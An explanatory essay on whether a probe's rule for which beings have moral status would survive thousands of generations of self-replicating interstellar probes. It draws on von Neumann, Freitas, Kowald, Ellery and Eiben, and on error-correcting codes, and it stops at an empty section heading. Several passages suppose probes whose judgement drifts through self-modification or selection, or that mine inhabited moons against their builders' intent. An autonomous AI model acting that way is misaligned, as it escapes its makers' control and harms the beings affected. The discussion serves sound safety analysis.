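# Preserving moral-status criteria across lineages of self-replicating interstellar probes

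## The probes, the criterion and what staying unchanged would mean

A self-replicating interstellar probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. Nobody has built one. Most writing on such probes concerns the Fermi paradox, the question of why a galaxy with so many old stars shows no sign of other civilisations. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in the early 1980s that a single civilisation with a working probe would eventually reach every star, so the absence of probes here suggests that nobody exists to send them. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, defends that argument and expects humans to develop the technology soon.

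A probe that can reach any star may reach one with living things around it, and its programming will determine whether it takes their moon apart for raw material. Builders who cared about this could give the probe a criterion, a test for deciding whether a being counts morally. But the machine that met the aliens would probably be a remote descendant of the one the builders launched, produced by thousands of rounds of copying and perhaps of redesign. Its lineage (a probe and all its descendants) would have spread for millions of years without supervision. Could its criterion still be the same as the one the builders chose?

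### Von Neumann's scheme

Many writers call these craft von Neumann probes, a name Ellery avoids because readers confuse it with the "von Neumann architecture" of computers. In lectures given in 1949 and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann set out the logic of a machine that builds machines like itself, though he was not writing about spacecraft.

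He imagined an automaton afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts such as girders, switches and welding devices. The automaton carries a description, a physical chain whose links spell out in binary how to build some machine X. Von Neumann wrote this description as φ(X). Three units work on it:

- The constructor, A, follows φ(X) step by step and assembles X, using up the chain as it goes.
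- The copier, B, takes any chain and turns it into two identical chains, whatever they happen to describe.
- The controller, C, starts B, which leaves two copies of φ(X). It then has A build X from one of them. Finally it ties the new X to the remaining copy and cuts the pair loose.

The machine can also reproduce itself, because X can be any machine, including the combination A + B + C. When the automaton receives the description φ(A + B + C), it produces A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, which is identical to the original. The description never has to contain a description of itself, because B mechanically copies it for the child.

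Each generation therefore uses the description in two ways, as instructions for A and as a string for B to duplicate. Inheritance follows from this double use. Suppose the automaton also includes a device D that plays no part in reproduction. Random damage to the working parts of A, B or C will usually stop the automaton from reproducing. Damage to D is not passed on, because A builds the child's D from the description. A change in the description is passed on, because B copies the altered description and A builds what it specifies. A change in the passage for A, B or C typically makes the child sterile, but a change in the passage for D produces a child with a modified device, D′, that can still reproduce and passes D′ on to every later generation.

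Von Neumann did not discuss moral rules, but his scheme implies, uncomfortably, that they could change without ending a lineage of probes. A probe needs its mining and welding equipment to reproduce, but not a rule about which beings matter. The criterion is part of D, so it is one of the few things that can change in this way.

Von Neumann also held that above some minimum level of complexity a machine can build others more complicated than itself. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions of parts. A lineage above that level could improve its design as well as copy it.

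### Freitas's probe

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical history of the field, credits Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating interstellar probe, in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). He started from Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an unmanned flight past Barnard's star, and scaled it up so that the ship could stop when it arrived. His design weighs about 10.7 million tons at launch, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and cruises at 12% of the speed of light.

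On arrival, the probe goes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-ton package, the seed. The seed carries nine kinds of robot, including miners, chemical refiners and assemblers. For 500 years the robots mostly build more of themselves, until the seed has grown into a factory of about 346,000 tons. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe. Freitas calculated that the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe without first growing into a factory.

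His method of storing the design matters more here. The seed carries six read-only memory units, each holding the full plans for the probe, seed and factory, about nine trillion bits. Three stay near the factory, and robots bury the other three in rock vaults on the far side of the moon in case of catastrophe. When the factory needs data, the computer picks two of the nearby units at random and reads them in parallel. If they differ, it uses the third to break the tie. Before launch, the computer fills the new probe's six units with data polled from at least three of the old ones. An error gets through only if the same position is corrupted in more than one unit.

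Freitas ended with short sections on evolution and ethics. In the first, he took the mutation rate of genes, roughly one in a million, as typical and concluded that significant evolution would need at least a million generations, or a billion years. Since probes could explore the galaxy in about ten million years, he expected little evolution in the first waves. Probes that met and compared designs, as in sexual reproduction, might evolve significantly in 1,000 to 10,000 generations. These figures estimate how long better designs take to emerge, but a single unlucky change could be enough to lose a rule. They therefore give less reason to expect a criterion to stay unchanged than to expect the machinery to.

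In the section on ethics, he asked whether a probe may exploit an inhabited system if its inhabitants fall below some level of intellect. He also asked whether the probe's makers should program how it responds to living things, perhaps with rules modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He did not ask whether that programming would survive the mutations he had just described.

Later writers approached the same gap in different ways. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, warned in an essay on interstellar probes that a probe's artificial intelligence might change, through radiation or by connecting data in new ways, and then make choices its senders never intended. He also asked whether a probe can have a conscience. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) raises the possibility that a mutated probe loses its original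 goals and destroys what it was built to find. Cooper's *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* (2014) is the closest in subject. Cooper expects probes to spread across the galaxy, with both good and bad consequences, and argues that humans must take responsibility for what the probes do. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that responsibility unless something in the first probe still governed the later ones.

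No published work appears to address directly whether a probe's criterion for moral status would last. The recent work closest in method is *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), which models how beliefs in AI systems mutate, drift and undergo selection, but does not cover spacecraft or moral status.

### A running example

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes that stars lie 5 light years apart, probes fly at 1% of the speed of light, and each probe takes 500 years to build its successor. These round numbers make a convenient running example.

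| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Travel between neighbouring stars | 500 years |
| Building a new probe | 500 years |
| One generation | 1,000 years |
| One million years | 1,000 generations, 5,000 light years |
| A line across the galaxy (100,000 light years) | 20,000 generations, 20 million years |
| Filling 100 billion stars | about 100 billion copyings |

The spacing is reasonable, since Ellery gives a local density of about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, or one star per cube a little over six light years on a side. The generation time also agrees with Freitas's, although his ship is much faster, reaching the nearest targets in about 50 years, and his seed needs 1,000 years on the ground.

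Other estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy are much shorter. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives 650,000 years for probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and an upper limit of 2 million years from the astrophysicist Michael Hart. Neither figure leaves room for a 500-year stop every five light years. Only longer hops, not faster ships, would reduce the number of generations. At a tenth of the speed of light, each journey between stars would take 50 years and the whole crossing would take 11 million years instead of 20 million, but the line would still be 20,000 copies long.

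### Depth and total copyings

A probe's depth, the number of copyings between it and the first probe, determines how likely it is to have the original criterion. If each copying preserves the criterion with probability p, the criterion survives n generations with probability pⁿ. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, sets out the general result that any constant chance of failure, however small, takes the odds of survival towards zero over time. But a line that crosses the galaxy goes through only 20,000 generations, so the size of that chance matters a great deal. With one failure in 10,000 copyings, only about 13% of these lines would arrive with the criterion intact. At Freitas's borrowed rate of one in a million, 98% would.

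The chance that the criterion fails somewhere depends on the total number of copyings. At one failure in a million, 100 billion copyings would produce about 100,000 separate failures. To be 99% sure that the criterion survives along one line of probes across the galaxy, the builders need a failure rate of about one in two million copyings, but to be as sure that it survives in every probe, they need one in ten trillion.

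Which figure matters depends on what a faulty probe can do. If it only misjudges the beings in its own system, a small proportion of faulty probes means a small proportion of bad encounters. If it leaves more descendants than its neighbours, or attacks them, one failure may be enough to cause widespread harm. Timing matters too, because every later probe on that branch inherits an early error, while a late one may affect a single star.

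Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives a reason for optimism about the total number of copyings. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times as many copyings as probes would need to fill the galaxy, yet many people never develop cancer. Wiley argues that engineers could do far better than cells. However, the comparison is little guide to depth, the number of successive copyings in a single lineage. Cells in an adult are at most a few thousand divisions from the fertilised egg, and each new body restarts the count from a single cell, whereas a line of probes has no such reset.

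Redundant storage helps with both risks, but Eubanks shows that extra copies protect data only to the extent that they fail independently. If all the copies share one constant risk, the probability of survival again falls towards zero. Six memory units in separate vaults will survive a cosmic ray, but they will also preserve any mistake the builders made before launch.

### Which beings count

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, so others can wrong it, not merely damage it. People disagree about what confers this status, and two rival answers are prominent in writing about aliens.

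The philosopher Peter Singer defends sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy, as the criterion for moral status. In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017) he argues that equal amounts of suffering are equally bad, whatever the sufferer's species or planet. His main argument against requiring intelligence is that infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail the test, and almost nobody accepts that their interests count for nothing.

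In *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, the theologian Ted Peters sorts aliens into inferiors, peers and superiors by rational intelligence, partly because he finds that other writers in the field use no other scale. He would grant human-style dignity to peers but not to beings well below them. He thinks feeling matters too, and writes that protecting less intelligent aliens from suffering "trumps exploitation, though it would not entirely exclude it".

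A criterion based on suffering and one based on reasoning would give different answers for some beings. A grazing animal on a distant planet might suffer without ever reasoning, and a machine might reason without feeling anything. It therefore matters whether the criterion stays the same, because a lineage that began with one and ended with the other would treat some of the beings it met very differently. The example used here is "A being counts if it can suffer", because its simplicity makes the difficulties easier to see.

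### Text, reading and conduct

"Staying unchanged" can refer to the criterion's text, its reading, or the probe's conduct. The text is the stored sentence. The reading is how a probe interprets that sentence, which determines which creatures pass the test. Conduct is whether the probe acts on the result. Drift is a change in any of these that the builders did not intend.

In ordinary character encoding the sentence takes about 250 bits. Each of Freitas's memory units holds nine trillion, so a single random error in a unit has roughly one chance in 37 billion of hitting the sentence. A probe can also check the text by simple comparison.

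An unchanged reading of the criterion is much harder to define. Singer points out that humans recognise suffering by analogy, from nervous systems like their own, similar behaviour and shared ancestry. This method is already harder to apply to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like creature 600 million years ago. An alien would share no ancestry with humans and might have no nerves, leaving mainly behaviour as evidence. Suppose that in generation 4,000 a probe redesigns its sensors, and the new software recognises pain only where it finds something like a nerve cell. Every bit of the criterion's text would be intact, but the probe would exclude a whole biosphere without such cells from moral consideration.

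Some changes in how a probe reads the criterion would be improvements, which complicates the definition of drift. A probe might discover a form of suffering its builders never imagined and start counting beings they would have overlooked. This is drift if the builders meant a fixed list of signs, but if they meant whatever can in fact suffer, the probe is carrying out their intention better than they could. Singer advises giving a possible sufferer the benefit of the doubt, with a discount for uncertainty, but leaves the size of the discount to somebody's judgement. The probe can't easily ask its builders, because from 1,000 light years away a question and its answer take 2,000 years.

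A probe's conduct can violate the criterion even when the text is intact and the probe reads it correctly. The probe may correctly classify creatures under a moon's ice as able to suffer, and still mine the moon because another part of its control system gives more weight to finishing the factory. Testing a child probe's verdicts on sample cases before launch would not expose this fault.

### Three threats

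Copying error is the clearest threat in von Neumann's scheme, and it affects the text most directly. Engineers can defend against it well with error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy for a machine to find and repair damage. These codes are far more powerful than Freitas's majority vote, but they protect only the symbols, and a probe also depends on the physical equipment that reads those symbols and acts on them.

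Self-modification mainly threatens how the criterion is interpreted. A probe intelligent enough to cope with an unknown planet might also be able to design a successor that differs from itself, even with every checksum intact. One possible safeguard is reflective stability, which means that an agent able to rewrite itself chooses to keep its present goals. Even a reflectively stable agent would have to predict correctly how its successor will interpret the criterion's wording.

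Selection, the spread of variants that copy themselves faster or survive better, mostly affects conduct. Suppose that, out of respect for suffering beings, each generation of probes spends ten extra years surveying moons before mining them. A variant that skipped the survey would be 200,000 years ahead after 20,000 generations, a lead of about 1,000 light years. The variant has to arise before selection can favour it, but with 100 billion copyings it has many chances to arise.

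## Kowald's probe, whose parts get worse with each generation

Axel Kowald, who worked at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, described a kind of copying error in the machines that carry out a probe's stored instructions. In his model, it ends a lineage after about 45 generations. A probe can compare its stored text with a spare copy, bit by bit, but that comparison would not find this error.

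### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

The idea comes from cell biology. A cell keeps its instructions in DNA. To make a protein, it copies the relevant section into messenger RNA, and a molecular machine called a ribosome reads the copy and assembles the protein. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so existing ribosomes help build new ones. They also make mistakes, and a faulty ribosome may build others with more faults, even if the DNA has no errors.

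In 1963 Leslie Orgel suggested that this loop could run out of control, and he proposed it as a cause of ageing. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, write his model as

eₜ₊₁ = E + αeₜ

Here eₜ is the error rate at step t, E is the rate at which even sound machinery makes mistakes, and α measures how strongly errors in the present machinery produce errors in the next. If α is below 1, the error rate climbs for a while and settles at E / (1 − α). If α is 1 or more, it climbs without limit. Take a baseline of 5 errors per 10,000. With α at 0.5, the rate levels off at 10 per 10,000. With α at 1.5, the main value in the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, it passes 600 per 10,000 on the tenth step. Orgel and Kowald call this runaway an error catastrophe. (Biologists also use the phrase for the loss of a genome to miscopying, which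 is a different process.)

Kowald accepts that living cells normally stay on the safe side of the threshold. Many experiments have found no more faulty proteins in old cells than in young ones. In yeast, Zheng and colleagues replaced one gene with a variant from another strain, which cut errors in protein-building by about 8% and lengthened the cells' lives by about 9%. That links accuracy to lifespan, but it doesn't show errors growing out of control.

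For probes, the more useful figure is the difference in error rates between copying instructions and carrying them out. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, ribosomes make about one error in 10,000, while DNA replication makes one in 100 million.

### Forty-five generations

A probe contains the same kind of loop, since its machines build the machines of the next probe. They cut, weigh, solder and weld with finite precision, and their deviations affect how well the next set works. Nobody knows enough about self-replicating factories to model this in detail, so Kowald offered what he called a toy model. In it, S is the functional status of a probe, or how well it works compared with the original. S falls by a constant factor q in each generation n:

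S(n) = qⁿ

The time T that a probe needs to build its successor grows as S approaches a critical level, Sd. Below that level it can't build one at all:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − Sd)

Kowald set q to 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, and Sd to 0.1. The constant k is 425, which makes the first generation take 500 years, because 425 / (0.95 − 0.1) = 500. As S nears 0.1 the bottom of the fraction nears zero, and the building time shoots up. With stars 5 light years apart, the formulas give these values:

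| Generation | Functional status | Years to build a successor | Distance from home (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 50 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 100 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 | 150 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 200 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 | 220 |
| 45 | 9.9% | never | 225 |

The lineage takes 29,000 years to cover its first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. A lineage without any loss would cover 225 light years in 45,000 years and keep going. In the running example, a line across the galaxy is 20,000 copies long, and Kowald's probes stop less than 0.25% of the way along it.

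In Kowald's model, all probes of the same generation are equally worn. His formula looks like pⁿ, the chance that a criterion survives n copyings, but it doesn't describe a chance. If each copying had a 95% chance of being perfect, a tenth of all lines would still be perfect after 45 generations, whereas in Kowald's model none would be.

Software plays no part in any of this. The decline happens, Kowald writes, "without a single bit being changed" in the ship's computers.

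### A perfect text and a failing judge

Kowald did not write about moral rules, so applying his model to a moral-status criterion is an inference. To apply the sentence "A being counts if it can suffer", a probe needs cameras, chemical detectors and processors, which an earlier probe had to build. If one generation builds detectors that miss faint signals, its descendants will exclude creatures whose reactions are weak or slow, even though the criterion's text is still perfect. The result is much the same as when a probe redesigns its sensors to look only for nerve cells, except that no probe has redesigned anything.

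A fault in the constructor A can affect every device D that A builds, which qualifies von Neumann's point that damage to a D stays with the parent. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error, which might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, "even with an unchanged blueprint". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape without changing the genes. A defect like that could be worse for the criterion than Kowald's general decline, since it need not slow reproduction.

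Kowald's model uses a single number for the condition of the whole probe, so it can't show which ability fails first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that recognising suffering in an unfamiliar creature requires a functional status of at least 0.5, while building a copy requires only 0.1. The probes then lose the ability to recognise such suffering in generation 14 but keep copying themselves for another thirty generations. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, about 97% of the stars that the lineage reaches would receive probes that could still mine but had lost this ability. Selection would not remove these probes, because they don't need the ability to reproduce.

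### Why builders might accept the decline

Kowald concedes that engineers could in principle build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, as cells do, but he argues that nobody would want to.

Kowald expects the technology to grow out of mining. Robots that process ore on distant asteroids would lead to robots that build outposts at nearby stars, useful for science and as an early warning of attack. Once a machine can build telescopes and power stations, self-replication requires little more than extra blueprints. But the benefit shrinks with distance, because remote systems pose less of a threat and each new star adds fewer discoveries. The wait also grows, and even without any decline, probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. Long-lived animals on Earth survive for 100 to 200 years, and Kowald guesses that members of a species that had abolished ageing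 would live about 1,000 on average, because accidents and disease would still kill them. He argues that individuals with finite lives prefer projects that benefit them while they are alive.

The builders will therefore want speed. A probe with very low accuracy can't finish a copy, while one with very high accuracy spends time on inspections, rejected parts and building the inspection machines. Kowald places the fastest design between these extremes, below the accuracy needed to avoid the catastrophe. Builders might choose somewhat more accuracy to reach more stars, but he thinks they would always stop short of that threshold. Each civilisation would end up with a small sphere of probes around it, which would explain why none has turned up here.

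The same logic would apply even more strongly to the moral-status criterion, though this is also an inference. If builders in a hurry reduce the accuracy of parts that a probe needs for reproduction, they have even less reason to spend time on equipment for judging the moral status of aliens.

### How much depends on the 5%

Kowald assumes the constant loss of 5% and does not derive it from any machine, yet the distance the lineage travels depends heavily on it. With a loss of 1% per generation, his formula gives about 1,150 light years before copying stops, and with 0.1% it gives about 11,500. At 0.01% the lineage could cross the galaxy.

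*Self-Replication* (2026), a simulation by the volunteer group Project Dyson, shows the same sensitivity over a much shorter chain. It starts with one self-replicating factory and aims for 10,000. With a 5% loss per generation, 31% of runs fell short. With a 2% loss, 2% of runs failed, and with 1% or less none did. The group's published times for runs without any loss are inconsistent (25 to 34 years in one place, 15 in another), so only the direction of the effect deserves much weight.

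The formula also leaves out the threshold from which Kowald's argument began. In Orgel's equation, accurate machinery gets slightly worse and then settles, whereas in S(n) = qⁿ any value of q below 1 eventually leads to collapse. Kowald raises this objection himself and replies that the model is only meant to illustrate a catastrophe already under way. That is fair, but it means that the equations give no evidence that probes would be on the wrong side of the threshold. That claim rests on his economic argument, which relies on a curve relating accuracy to building time that is only a sketch without numbers.

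Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, give each machine a rank that reflects its ability to produce capable offspring. They prove that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to child, and that a machine escapes this only if its rank meets a certain threshold. They also simulated a robot arm that picks up and places the components of another arm. Placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed, but sensing the errors and correcting them with feedback prevented the decline. Assembling a simple arm is much easier than mining a moon, but the simulation shows that the decline is avoidable in at least one simulated machine.

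In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes eliminate the cumulative catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration can keep manufacturing accurate over the generations. The codes don't solve Kowald's problem, because the probe's parts get worse even though its data stay intact. Calibration does address the problem, but Ellery gives it one sentence and cites a popular history of precision engineering.

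A blog article, *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), explains why each probe should calibrate its sensors against something that never changes, such as the light a particular atom emits or the spacing of atoms in a crystal, rather than against its parent's sensors. If a parent's length sensor reads 1% high, and the parent uses it to set the child's sensor, the child will make faulty parts and report them as correct.

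This would work better for a machine tool than for a judge of suffering. A probe can check a camera against a known wavelength and a processor against sums with known answers, but it can't use a physical constant to check whether the two together still recognise pain. The builders could store recordings of animals with the correct verdicts, and each probe could test its child on them. But the recordings go straight to the processors, so a child with failing sensors would pass. Testing the sensors separately would fix that, though the stored examples would still come from Earth.

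### Builders who care about distant aliens

Kowald's economic argument is hard to defend because it has to hold for every civilisation, and one exception could fill the galaxy with probes. Ellery points out that a species may want to outlive its star or gather military intelligence about the whole galaxy, and that later generations of probes cost the senders nothing. Kowald could answer that accuracy still slows the early generations, which are the ones the senders live to see. But without numbers, we can't tell whether the delay is 5 years or 500.

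He also leaves out builders who care about beings they will never meet, and for whom a harm done in 40,000 years is still a harm. They would not necessarily want a probe that can copy itself forever. They might welcome a lineage that dies out after 225 light years, because it would never reach most of the galaxy's inhabitants, provided that the probes' judgement outlasted their ability to mine. These builders would have good reason to pay for unusually accurate judging equipment, even though it would not speed up replication.

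### Ageing in flight and parts that are hard to make

It is unclear whether any builders could achieve that accuracy. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on Centauri Dreams, Marinko (2026) argues that writers pass too quickly over how a probe would make its parts. On Earth, separating useful minerals from rock relies on gravity and water, and smelting needs furnace linings that are themselves made in a furnace. As far as Marinko knows, nobody has worked out, at the level of actual industrial processes, how to close that loop on an asteroid.

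Two of the doubts bear directly on the criterion, and one is ageing in flight. Radiation damages materials, metals creep, solder joints diffuse into their surroundings, and tin grows fine whiskers. The repair systems age too. The best evidence on how long machines last in space comes from the Voyager spacecraft, which have survived for about 50 years with many instruments switched off. A single journey in the running example takes ten times as long. Kowald's model counts losses only when one probe builds another, so wear in transit would add to his 5%.

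The other is closure, the share of its own parts that a replicating system can make. Marinko notes that a 1980 NASA study assumed about 90–96%, with the rest, the hardest items to make, coming from home: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Several readers of the article objected that asteroids contain plenty of carbon compounds, from which a probe could make plastic insulation, and one suggested packing the craft in ice as a shield against radiation. They were less confident about chips, which a reader who appeared to work in the industry called by far the biggest hurdle.

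A probe would also use its sensors and semiconductors to judge whether a creature can suffer. If these are the parts that probes make worst, judgement could decline faster than mining or welding, and the judge in the illustration could fail before generation 14. Builders could instead send a stock of finished chips. These would avoid the decline Kowald describes, since no worn factory made them, but they would age in storage and each copying would use some up. A lineage that ran out might design cruder chips to make from local material, and would then be running its original criterion on hardware that its builders had never tested.

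## Ellery and Eiben's replicator, designed not to evolve

Alex Ellery, the engineer who expects self-replicating probes soon, and A. E. Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, worry about machines that keep working while their instructions change. This is the reverse of Kowald's probes, which fail with their data intact. *To evolve or not to evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben 2019) describes a replicator designed never to evolve. The paper does not discuss moral rules, but a design that kept every instruction fixed would also keep the text of a moral-status criterion fixed.

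### A machine for the Moon

The replicator would build industrial infrastructure on the Moon from lunar rock. Each machine would make two more per generation, giving about two million after 13 generations. A 3D printer would make the parts, including the circuits, from a design stored in magnetic core memory, where the direction of magnetisation of a small ferrite ring represents one bit. By 2022 Ellery's group had printed electric motors but not the vacuum tubes that the replicator's computers need.

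Ellery and Eiben fear that self-replicating machines could multiply without limit and change in form and function. They propose several layers of defence, modelled on how a navy protects its ships from air attack.

| Layer | What it is meant to stop | Needs a supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| One central factory builds every machine | Exponential growth | Yes |
| Salt comes only from Earth | Further copying | Yes |
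| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from one lunar site | Further copying | Yes |
| Fixed weights in the neural networks | Unsupervised learning | No |
| Machines receive signals but never transmit | Pooling of computing power | No |
| Error-correcting codes | Changes in the instructions | No |
| A cap on generations | Endless copying | No |

The two withheld supplies act as kill switches. Without salt, the machines can't make clear glass, silicone plastics or motor magnets, and without the four metals they can't make tool steel or vacuum tube cathodes. Ellery and Eiben reject the central factory as impractical because it gives up the exponential growth that makes a replicator attractive.

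### Losing the supplier

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, concludes that only the codes, not the kill switches, would work on an interstellar probe. A probe has to find all its materials where it lands, so no one can withhold them, and the salt switch would fail even on Mars.

Other safety proposals also depend on a supplier. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, publishes guidelines that require any self-replicating machine to need something found only where people deliberately supply it, such as a component or an exotic energy source. A probe designed to copy itself from raw asteroids breaks this rule. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines store no plans and a central computer sends them each instruction as they work.

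A transmitter at home could in principle broadcast the criterion directly to every probe, since radio travels a hundred times faster than the probes in the running example. The text would then no longer pass through 20,000 copyings. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, an online proposal, similarly has each machine download its instructions from one higher in a hierarchy instead of copying its own, though its author later added that checksums and error correction are probably enough. But a home transmitter would have to run for some 20 million years, and a probe that lost the signal would have to stop or fall back on its own copy.

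Fixed weights and radio silence need no supplier, but both would have drawbacks. A probe with fixed networks can't learn to recognise suffering in creatures unlike any in its training. Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge a "quandary", because printed analogue circuits vary and each machine has to adjust its weights slightly to match its own hardware. That adjustment could change how probes interpret a criterion in every generation. Radio silence stops probes from pooling their computing power, but it also stops two branches of a lineage from comparing criteria and noticing that one has drifted.

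Ellery models the cap on generations on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. The machine's memory would end in a tail of blank memory cells. Before each copying, the machine would physically remove one of these cells, and its child would inherit the shortened tail. Copying would stop when the tail ran out. Limiting each machine to two children requires a second counter, and if that counter jams, the machine copies itself without limit, much as a cancer cell does. As a last resort, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus that would disable the neural networks of any machine that began a third child.

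Ellery calculates that 24 generations would yield 424 billion machines, enough for the whole galaxy, but this figure doesn't account for distance. In the running example, 24 generations reach only 120 light years, a region with about 29,000 stars. To cross the galaxy in 24 journeys, each probe would have to fly more than 4,000 light years. At the example's distances, a generation cap that allowed a crossing would have to be near 20,000, which is far too high to restrain the population, though it would still limit a lineage's depth.

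### How a code repairs damage

The simplest code is repetition with majority voting, the method in Freitas's probe. Three copies correct one error per bit but triple the memory.

A parity bit takes much less storage. The machine adds one bit to a group so that the number of ones is even. If a single bit flips, the count becomes odd, so the machine can detect the error but not locate it. Several overlapping parity checks can locate it. In the Hamming (7,4) code, four data bits and three parity bits occupy positions 1 to 7. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, only the second and third checks fail. The checks have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the failed checks add up to the position of the error, here 2 + 4 = 6. The machine then flips that bit back.

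The general measure of a code's strength is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. A code allows only some strings, called codewords. If every two codewords differ in at least d positions, the machine can correct e errors as long as 2e + 1 ≤ d, because the damaged string is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. Three-fold repetition allows only 000 and 111, so d is 3 and the code corrects one error. Hamming (7,4) also has a distance of 3, but it requires only 75% more memory, compared with 200% more for three-fold repetition.

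Reed–Solomon codes store data as points on a curve. In the simplest case, two numbers determine a straight line, and a machine stores four points on that line instead of the two numbers. If one point is corrupted, the other three still line up, so the machine can identify the bad point and recover the numbers. Real Reed–Solomon codes use more complicated curves and arithmetic that never needs rounding, and each point is a symbol, usually a group of eight bits. One version common in spacecraft turns 223 data symbols into 255 and can repair up to 16 bad symbols anywhere in the block. These codes work well against damage to a run of neighbouring bits, which a scratch or a particle track might cause, because the damage affects only a few symbols.

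Spacecraft often nest one error-correcting code inside another, and Ellery and Eiben point out that engineers can reach any target error rate by repeating the nesting, which takes more memory. The memory needed grows slowly as the target falls, because each fixed amount of extra redundancy divides the error rate by a roughly constant factor.

### A trillion bits and 100 billion copyings

Suppose the full plans for a probe take up a trillion bits, about a ninth of Freitas's figure, and each bit has a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of being wrong after each copying. Ellery and Eiben consider that error rate routine for space systems. A probe with a single copy of the plans would make about 1,000 errors each time it copied them.

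With three copies and a vote on each bit, an error gets through only if two copies are wrong in the same place. The chance of that is 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, for one bit, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ each time a trillion bits are copied. With five copies, three have to be wrong in the same place, which can happen in ten combinations. With seven, four have to be wrong, which can happen in 35.

| Copies of the file | Chance of any wrong bit per copying | Expected faulty copyings in 100 billion |
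|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.001 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |

Three copies would not be enough, because a single line of probes across the galaxy would have about a 6% chance of picking up an error, and the galaxy as a whole would contain hundreds of thousands of separate faults. Ellery and Eiben recommend five copies, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five computers. With five, the chance of even one wrong bit in any probe would be one in a thousand.

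The criterion itself is much smaller, at 250 bits. With three copies, the chance that an error ever reaches it in all 100 billion copyings is less than one in 10,000. But the software that interprets the criterion may take up a large part of the file, and an error there can change how the criterion is interpreted even if its text stays the same.

The Reed–Solomon code adds 14% to the file, whereas voting among seven copies adds 600%. Under the same assumptions, the code's chance of failure per copying is about 10⁻¹⁰³. The difference in storage would matter for Ellery's lunar machine. The paper gives 2.5 million bits per cubic metre for core rope memory, a read-only relative of core memory. At that density, a trillion bits would fill a cube 74 metres on a side, and five copies would need five such cubes.

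No physical machine fails as rarely as once in 10¹⁰³ attempts, so a figure that small shows only that random bit flips will not cause the probe to fail.

### Errors that hit every copy at once

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose that one bit error in a billion has a shared cause and corrupts the same bit in every copy, perhaps because one faulty print head wrote them all. Shared errors alone would then give each copying a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, or about 100,000 faulty copyings across the galaxy, whether there are five copies or seventy. To get the expected number of faulty copyings below 0.01, the builders would have to keep shared faults below one per ten trillion copyings, a rate too low for anyone to test before launch.

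The voting circuit is another shared part. If it fails, it can get a bit wrong even when every copy is right.

Von Neumann took up that problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). He assumed that every component, including the ones that vote, gives the wrong output with some probability ε. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, a majority voter produces an error with probability

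ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is below one in six, repeated voting keeps errors from accumulating. With ε at 1%, for example, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however long the chain of voters. It can't fall below 1%, because the last voter itself fails 1% of the time. To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and counted the signal as correct when nearly all of them agreed. With components that failed 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gave a wrong result in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 did so in about one in six billion.

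So a checker doesn't have to be perfect, and a probe can in principle build a reliable judge from unreliable parts, though this takes an enormous amount of hardware. The proof requires the components to fail independently and ε to stay low, below about 1% in the bundle design. If worn factories made components 5% more likely to fail in each generation, to borrow Kowald's rate, a probe that started at 0.5% would cross that limit after 16 generations, and adding wires would no longer help.

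### The copied checker

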